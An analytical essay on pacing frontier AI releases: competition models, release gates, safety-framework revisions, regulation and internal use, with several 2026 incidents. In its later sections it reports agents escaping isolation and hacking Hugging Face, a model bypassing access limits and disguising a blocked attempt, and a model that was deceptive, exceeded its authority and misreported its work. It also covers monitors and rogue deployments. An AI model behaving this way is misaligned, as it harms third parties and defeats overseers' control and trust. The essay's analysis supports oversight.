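Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it turns out to be harmful, also does damage of 3 in each. If society can't learn from the first period whether AI is harmful, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one third. If full adoption in the first period always reveals any harm and society can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of one half, because society risks only one bad period to find out whether the next will be good. (The 2024 manuscript prints a higher limit because of a sign error.) If society can't stop, the prospect of learning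 should make an optimist adopt more slowly, while a pessimist may want to adopt a little to find out whether AI is harmful.

In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans favours small-scale experiments over a pause. That makes sense if small experiments reveal most harms, but in his own model an experiment on 1 per cent of users would find a real harm only 1 per cent of the time.

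Both accounts apply to AI, but to different harms. A developer can measure a model's skill at hacking before release, so time spent testing is useful. For harms that build up over months of conversation, the best plan is a limited release that the developer can reverse.

### The release-timing game

Competition makes waiting more expensive. Landolt and colleagues assumed a fixed cost to the developer for each week of delay, but the real cost depends on what rivals do. In the trial example, even a perfect one-month trial is not worthwhile for the developer if the developer permanently loses more than about 14 per cent of its later customers during that month.

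*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models this problem as a game between two firms. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It is labelled preliminary and incomplete, and some of its derivations are wrong.

Each firm's model improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The firm that releases first takes 70 per cent of the market and the other 30 per cent, or they split it equally if they release together. In the numerical example, a firm that releases at time *t* earns:

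*e*^(−0.1*t*) × (1 − *e*^(−*t*)) × market share

The middle term is the model's quality, and the term before it discounts later income. Harm to society is the square of the gap between the model's current quality and full quality, so the least finished models do the most harm.

In the model's units of time, a firm without rivals would release at 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. If a firm with a rival plans to release at 2.40, it can expect the other to release slightly earlier and take most of the market. Each firm therefore has a reason to release before the other, and the date gets earlier until it reaches 0.38, when releasing a poor AI model first earns no more than releasing a good one second.

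Qi's formulas imply that one firm releases early and the other waits, although Qi concludes that both release at 0.38. If its rival releases at 0.38, a firm earns 0.153 by releasing at the same time and 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. Qi's main conclusion still holds, because both firms release before the social optimum, but the second firm is only slightly early.

| Case | Result in the preprint | What its formulas give |
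|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Both release at 0.38 | One at 0.38, the other at 2.40 |
| Minimum quality standard, set at the social optimum | Both at 2.64 | The same |
| Safety tax equal to the harm | Both at 0.78 | One at 0.78, the other at 2.54 |
| Enforced commitments to wait | Both at 2.40 | The same |
| More competitors | Earlier release | Earlier only if the first firm keeps 70% of the market |
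| Compulsory wait after development ends | A worse model | The same model, released later |

The minimum standard works by preventing early release, but a weak standard could do harm. If firms may release from 0.65 onwards, both release at 0.65, because sharing the market equally at that point is more profitable than going second at 2.40. That outcome is worse than having no standard, on the preprint's own measure of welfare.

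The safety tax makes an unfinished model less profitable but does not remove the advantage of being first. According to Qi, the tax closes 54 per cent of the welfare gap between an unregulated market and the social optimum. That figure happens to be the same after the correction.

The result on commitments depends on enforcement. If both firms promise to wait until 2.40 and one releases just before then, that firm's market share rises from 50 to 70 per cent, which raises its income by 40 per cent. The rules of Qi's game prevent firms from breaking a credible promise by releasing earlier, but they leave open how real companies would hold each other to one.

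With more competitors, Qi still assumes that the first firm takes 70 per cent of the market and the others split the rest, so each additional firm makes coming second less attractive. If the first firm instead gained seven customers for every three that each rival gained, the early release would stay at 0.38 however many firms there were. The claim that concentration improves safety therefore depends on this assumption about market shares. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers the claim some support, citing work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry moves resources towards speed.

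Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse because firms would stop development sooner to get into the queue, but the proof doesn't support this. A delay that applies to both firms reduces the income from releasing first and from releasing second by the same proportion, so neither has a reason to finish earlier.

Qi also assumes that extra development time makes a model safer, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong. Which assumption fits AI depends on how the developer spends the time, because testing and repairs may reduce the harm, while more training may only produce a more dangerous model.

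### Launches that came close together

Qi takes November 2025 as confirmation that firms release models at around the same time. According to the preprint, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.1 on 12 November, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Qi says these launches fell within six days, but the dates given span twelve.

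A cluster like this is less surprising than it looks. If four companies each release a leading model every eight weeks, independently of each other, there is about a 4 per cent chance that all four releases in any eight-week period will fall within twelve days. Over a year, the chance of this happening at least once is about 23 per cent. Companies may also launch together because they received the same new chips at about the same time, or because they want to finish before the holidays. In the corrected game, companies release far apart, so the cluster is not evidence for it.

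The intervals between one company's releases are also ambiguous evidence about the effect of competition. Qi notes that 29 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and attributes the change to competition. More money, more computers and better training methods could also have shortened the interval.

Records of what companies said and did are better evidence of motive. Qi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025, after Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources from other products to speed up a response. This suggests that a rival's launch can change a developer's plans, but the Code Red came after the November cluster, so it can't explain that cluster.

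An experiment also suggests that companies that fall behind may take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which an unsafe choice let them move faster. Players who were behind made that choice more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A company has lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect, so its managers may behave differently from people in a game.

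### When waiting hands users to someone else

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay releases when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop if rivals carried on, as Qi reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays releasing a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

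Whether this makes waiting harmful depends on how many users leave and how dangerous the rival's product is. Suppose the careful developer runs the perfect trial from the earlier example, while a rival releases a similar product without one. If the rival's product also has a 5 per cent chance of the flaw, it is worth 90 at full exposure, the same as the careful developer's product without a trial. Users who leave are then no worse off than if the careful developer had not waited, so the trial makes society better off as long as some users stay.

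If the rival's product has a 10 per cent chance of the flaw, it is worth only 60. The trial now does more harm than good if more than about a third of users leave for the rival. So the argument for hurrying works only if the rival's product is worse than the careful developer's untested one, not just its tested one. Every developer can claim to be the careful one, so a company that uses this argument should say how many users it expects to lose and why it thinks the rival's product is more dangerous.

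Rivals may also both hold back without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when the risk is low, but at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium and both can hold back. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, so each firm's expectations of the other matter.

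Suppose each firm's profits would rise by 4 per cent a year if both firms raced, and safety research can keep up with half the racing speed. By the paper's formula, both firms do better by keeping to the safe speed once racing carries a disaster risk above about 2 per cent a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they may still race at a level of risk that the public would not accept.

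This restraint depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release, with a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, and makes it harder for either to trust the other to hold back. A developer that delays release for safety but keeps improving the model in private may therefore make its rivals less willing to wait.

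## Tests and approvals between stages

A developer that decides to wait before the next stage also has to decide what condition must be met first. A gate sets this condition, but a badly designed gate may never stop a release.

### What makes a gate effective

The developer should write the condition for moving to the next stage before it sees the test results. The condition should be one that a model can clearly fail, such as "at most 5 unauthorised payments in 1,000 simulated tasks", because almost any model that a company wants to sell can meet a vague condition like "safe enough". The developer should also name the person or committee that decides, and say what will happen if the model fails, such as a delay or a return to the previous stage.

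Even a good test becomes less reliable if the developer can retake it until a model passes. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and a test stops 80 per cent of unsafe models and 20 per cent of safe ones. Of the models that pass, 2.7 per cent are unsafe. If the developer can make a small change after each failure and has up to three attempts, with independent results, that figure rises to 5.2 per cent, because nearly half of the unsafe models now pass. The risk is lower if the developer fixes the underlying problem between attempts, but not if the change only helps the model pass the test. Each new attempt should therefore use questions that the developer hasn't trained the model on.

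### Thresholds, safety cases and reviews

The leading developers describe their gates in safety frameworks, which explain how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The evaluation group METR compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they included conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were insufficient.

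Most frameworks start from capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must take further precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, makes the final decision.

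A threshold determines when a developer needs safeguards, but not whether the safeguards are good enough. For that, a developer can write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough, not just point out that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

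A safety case can be short while a model is below a threshold, because tests show that it can't carry out the attack. Above the threshold, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using the ability, that the model won't use it unprompted, and that staff will notice if either claim turns out to be false. The more claims a safety case depends on, the more likely it is that one of them is false. If there are five independent claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent.

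A periodic review reassesses the risk at set intervals, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The table compares OpenAI's framework with those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using the versions Zhu (2026) collected in *Silent Revision*.

| Developer | Main trigger | What the developer must show | How rivals can affect the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches High or Critical | Its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
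| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | If it is well ahead of rivals, a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | It promises to delay only while it has a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | An adequate safety case | It may consider how much risk its model adds to what rivals' models already pose |

All three frameworks let rivals' behaviour affect the result. That can be reasonable, since withholding a model protects few people if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. But it also means one careless release can lower the standard at several companies.

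### How triggers and review dates have moved

A developer can also weaken a gate by rewriting it. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers, and checked whether the companies' own accounts of the revisions disclosed what had changed. The companies had published accounts for eight of the revisions, and those revisions contained 392 substantive changes. The accounts identified 36 per cent of the changes, mentioned only the general area of another 34 per cent, and left out the remaining 30 per cent.

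Across all 12 revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Several of these changes affected the conditions that trigger a gate.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of other improvements | A risk report every three to six months |
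| Google DeepMind | Threshold met if a model "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Threshold met if a model "has been used" to speed it up substantially from historical rates |
| Meta | No release of a high-risk model | Release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Microsoft | A discussion of the framework every six months | At least every twelve months |
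| Naver | Evaluation every three months, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | Assessment before launch and evaluation afterwards |
| xAI | Release only if a model is dishonest less than half the time on a set test | Criteria without that number |

Removing "can" from Google DeepMind's rule may matter more than removing the number. The old wording allowed a model to reach the threshold before anyone had used it to speed up research, whereas the new wording requires the speed-up to happen first.

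Some of these changes have advantages. Under Meta's old rule, no safeguard could make a high-risk model releasable, so the company had a reason to decide that a useful model wasn't high-risk. By testing on a calendar, Anthropic may catch gradual improvement that a measure of computing power would miss, but the calendar doesn't adjust to a sudden jump. Record-setting models come out about seven weeks apart, so if a company reviews its framework once a year, about seven will appear between reviews.

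An important weakness of the study is that Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and no second person coded the changes. Zhu also found that accounts failed to fully identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. But they omitted the two at similar rates, 33 and 30 per cent, so the study provides little evidence that companies leave out bad news more often than good. Zhu draws no conclusion about the companies' intent.

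### OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026

OpenAI's gates faced a series of real decisions within two months.

| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Tests could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity | Delay Astra and pause internal work below a stricter security standard |
| Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and the tests of Astra | Pause training of models meant for release for two weeks, and hold the largest planned run |
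| 28 August | New security requirements were in place | Restart the large run |
| 1 September | Astra broke into well-protected software, but its safeguards did well in OpenAI's tests | Rate Astra Critical and go ahead with its release |
| Announced 25 September | A research model had reached the internet on 20 September | Pause training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its work in tests | Shelve the October release |
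| 1 October | OpenAI had fixed the flaws its agents found in its defences | Resume training |

On 7 August, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra before it had proof that the model was Critical. This was sensible, since a model that can break into computers may be dangerous while the developer is still testing it. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

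However, the gate was incomplete because the 2025 version of the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the requirements while Astra's approval was pending. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023.

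One of the new rules came close to a complete gate. OpenAI now monitored every use of Astra with tools, and staff were expected to pause the activity if they received a top-priority alert and couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was false. The monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered.

The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it had seen some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

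The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient was weaker. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks with decoy targets nearby, to see if they would attack the decoys instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. By the end of September, however, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that in simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim relies on), according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A gate that uses only the developer's own tests can easily miss conflicting results like these.

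The incident on 20 September showed that a written rule can fail in practice. A research model that was meant to work offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, Mint reports. If this was a top-priority alert, the run should have been paused much sooner under the August rule. An automatic stop would not have depended on how quickly staff decided.

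Before it resumed training, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

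OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that its release gates could stop a product. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had been trying to make its models less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and a more persistent model may also carry on when it should stop and ask. The company shelved the release the day before its annual developer conference, when a new flagship model would have been especially useful.

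Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders can't tell from this where the bar was, or whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. OpenAI would have to publish both models' scores on the same tests, along with the pass mark, to show whether it had repaired the fault or lowered the bar.

### Government review before release

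An American executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which the government can examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI held a preview of GPT-5.6 for about 20 partners at the government's request, but didn't want such previews to become the default.

By early August, the administration had briefed some companies on a framework for the review, but Axios reported that the companies still didn't know how long it would take, who would examine the models, or what the government hoped to learn. The framework also didn't define "sufficient national risk", so although the review had a maximum length, it had no clear condition for passing. Because the review was voluntary, failing it had no certain consequence.

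The argument for making reviews mandatory is that voluntary ones put the burden on companies that cooperate. A rival that skips a 30-day review gains more than half the eight weeks that usually separate OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over testing don't lose out, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A government may also have intelligence on hostile states' plans that alerts it to threats a company doesn't know about.

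If the government has too few qualified testers, a mandatory review could cause harm by delaying every model, including those that defenders need to repair their systems. A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when the office misses it. If the developer may then release the model anyway, an overloaded office will let dangerous models through, but if the developer must keep waiting, the office can block a model indefinitely without giving a reason. The law could limit the review to models above a published capability threshold and let reviewers test them while the company does its own testing.

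Choosing a model's first users is a different power from reviewing its safety. A company with early access can improve its products or repair its software before competitors, so officials who choose the users also choose which businesses benefit. They may favour political allies or leave out organisations that criticise the government. The government has a conflict of interest too, because its own agencies may want to use a model's hacking abilities while few others have them. It could instead set security requirements, let any organisation that meets them apply, explain each refusal and allow appeals.

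### Approving changes in advance

These reviews are designed for new models, but developers also change products that people already use, and a full review of every change would be slow. Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI normally need a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, though, American law has allowed the FDA to authorise specified future changes together with the device, under what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan.

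The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on scans from more hospitals. It then sets out how it will develop, test and release each change, including the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. If a change follows the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without seeking a new authorisation. A change outside the plan may need one.

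Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans, and the plan requires strong evidence that each retrained version finds at least 90 per cent of them. The manufacturer tests a new version on 1,000 scans of strokes that weren't used in training. If the version finds 920, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 90.3 to 93.7 per cent, and it passes. If it finds 910, the interval starts at about 89.2 per cent, and it fails even though it found 91 per cent of the strokes. The plan would also need a limit on false alarms, because a program that marked every scan as a stroke would pass this test.

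The law also protects against a series of small declines. A manufacturer that wants to show its device is equivalent to one already on the market must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, not a version later changed under the plan.

Such a plan, like a fixed release calendar, would suit the parts around a frontier model better than the model itself, because a developer can't list the model's changes in advance. For example, a developer could get approval to loosen a filter as long as it still blocked 99 per cent of a hidden set of harmful requests, but replacing the model would require a full review.

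### Legal duties when a model changes

California and the European Union place duties on developers that release or change a frontier model, but neither requires a regulator's approval first.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

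The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. This lets the rule adapt to different products, but it also lets each developer decide when it has to report. A developer could treat each of a series of modest updates as too small to require a report, unless the state required it to compare each update with the last version that had one.

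In the EU, the strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk when its training uses more than 10^25 calculations. Companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment and judge the risks acceptable before putting a model on the market. They also send a report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

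If a planned change would seriously undermine the company's reasons for calling the risks acceptable, the company must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. This is closer to a gate than California's rule, because the assessment has to come first. But the company itself judges whether a change is that serious, and it may not see a need for an update if its tests miss a fault. Under the European Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies the model takes on its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

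OpenAI has a separate framework for both sets of rules. It applies its risk process to the covered models it has released and, in some cases, to internal use, where a model might get around human oversight.

California and the EU also regulate changes to the frameworks. In California, a large developer must publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification. Signatories of the EU's code must assess their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog. Zhu argues that these duties still let a company describe its changes too vaguely. Companies' accounts left 60 per cent of changes partly or wholly unidentified in revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in those made afterwards, though the comparison covers only three earlier revisions and five later ones. Zhu proposes that developers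 list every changed commitment and say whether it has become stronger or weaker.

### Gates before a release decision

Before a model reaches its release review, its developer has trained it and may have used it for months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore covers protections during research and internal use as well as after release.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Slower progress would give developers and reviewers more time to test each model before release. Delaying release alone wouldn't meet either request, because a developer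 could use the unreleased model to build its successor.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, Business Standard reports. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Business Standard mentions no test that a model must pass during those 14 days, so this appears to be only a waiting period.

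On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed something closer to a gate. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to have safeguards in place before their systems cross each successive capability threshold. The proposal would work as a gate only if outsiders could measure the thresholds and someone had the authority to stop a company from crossing one.

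## Use inside the company before release

A new model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The company's staff and automated systems may use it for weeks or months before release, so internal use is itself a stage, though few outsiders can observe it. Internal use has some advantages as a test because staff know what the model is supposed to do, can inspect records of its work, and can stop it without cutting off customers.

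A model may have much broader access inside the company that develops it than any customer would give it. An agent that helps write the company's software may be able to read private files, change code and start other programs. In early 2026, METR examined the risks from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found the agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and that METR knew of no company that strictly required humans to oversee what the agents did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they would operate outside the company's control, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within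 months.

### How long models stay inside

Developers rarely say when their staff began using a model, so outsiders can usually work out only a minimum interval.

| OpenAI model | What OpenAI has said | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running research model | It had produced a mathematical result by about 20 May 2026 and was still internal on 20 July | At least two months without release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal work was under way by 7 August, and release began on 3 September | At least 27 days |
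| "Internal Model 1" | Training began in May or June, with no plan to release it | It might never have had a public stage |

The figure for Astra is probably too low. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a model from the same family was already in a test run on 19 July, 46 days before the release, though customers may have received a different version.

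Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced. His interval differs from the one in the table, and he lists no cases to support his guess.

### The model that OpenAI paused

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave staff limited, monitored access to the model, then paused that access because of behaviour its tests had missed.

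In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions instead and submitted them on GitHub, a public site for code. To do this, it spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and were using it while the model was still internal. Six later record entries cited it.

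In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and, when a scanner blocked it, disguised its next attempt. OpenAI pointed out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so checking one action at a time isn't enough.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it. The employee who set the task then decides whether the model may continue. This review is quick, but an employee who wants the result may be too willing to dismiss a warning.

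OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It rated every action they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out. If OpenAI rated that case by its outcome, the rating is a poor guide to what a similar command might do next time.

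OpenAI said the experience supported iterative deployment, but it found these faults without giving the public the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many communicated with each other, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to Internal Model 1, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already had, also took part.

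Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

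OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

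The test also ran with fewer safeguards than customers have. It left out the usual instructions, filters and automatic reviews, and OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover it. In a later experiment, OpenAI added ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software, and the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had since improved its monitors using what it knew about the incident.

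A developer has a reason to remove filters in a hacking test, because it wants to know the most a model can do, and a filter that blocks an attack would make the model look safer than it is. Isolation and monitoring don't have this drawback, so the test can have weaker filters than the public product but much stronger containment.

The test also encouraged the behaviour. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

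Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, and a slower public release of Internal Model 1 could not have protected it. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks, and no court has yet ruled on the case.

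### The gap between the developer and the public

Delaying a release gives the developer more time to test a model, but it may also leave the public further behind the developer. If a developer finishes a model every eight weeks and releases each one eight weeks later, it has about one finished but unreleased model at any time. If it waits 24 weeks but keeps developing at the same speed, it has about three. If it also slows development to one model every 24 weeks, the number stays at about one.

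Kokotajlo is concerned about artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the first company that builds it to keep it secret for months while using it to automate research into even more powerful systems. A few dozen people would have to find out whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

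Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system that the group wrongly believes to be safe. Even if the system did what its creators wanted, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. If outside scientists could study the model and criticise the company's reasons for calling it safe, far more people could look for faults. He estimates 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower, but doesn't show how he arrived at this. He says he is not confident in the whole argument, and less confident in any particular remedy.

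The main argument against disclosure is that it could speed up rivals. A published high score shows them that a method works, helps them raise money, and may suggest what to try next. If the leading company's lead shrinks, it may also spend less time on safety. Kokotajlo used to find this convincing, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He compares secrecy about AI to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison fits foreign governments with spies better than it fits a smaller American company, which may learn a great deal from a public announcement.

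Some disclosures help rivals more than others. A competitor might save months by reading a description of a training method, but from a score on a hacking test it would mostly learn that such a score is possible. Outsiders need the score more than the method to prepare for the model, but they may also need to know how the company trained the model before they can judge whether it is safe.

### Gates before internal use

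OpenAI gated internal use in August when it paused some internal work on Astra. It acknowledged that until then it had concentrated its monitoring on internal products and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. Anthropic also plans to delay internal use, by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research.

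Running a dangerous test on a model is a form of internal use, so approval for internal use cannot always depend on the test's results. The developer should have isolation, monitoring and an automatic stop in place before the test starts. It could then add tools and permissions in steps, as a company might with an agent that pays invoices, and give more staff access only after each step.

### Reporting what internal models can do

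Kokotajlo wants companies to publish the best scores of their internal models, keep a public safety case up to date, and let employees criticise it without approval. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. No leading developer appears to have adopted all of these measures.

Companies sometimes disclose a capability before release. Anthropic described Mythos Preview although it did not plan to offer the model to the public, and OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before releasing it. But each company chose what to reveal and when. California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these go to a state emergency agency, so they do little to inform the public.

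### Outside evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator with access to internal systems could warn the public of a danger without publishing details that would help a rival. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give such evaluators access, and that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. What the evaluators may see and publish varies widely.

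| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Three researchers, six days on the premises | A public report that notes important redactions |
| Pilot review at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Two accompanied researchers, with internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions independently |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No company veto, but narrow redactions that METR may challenge publicly |

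The first investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined how the agents had reasoned and worked together, but its scope was limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that, because there was so much material, the researchers also delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

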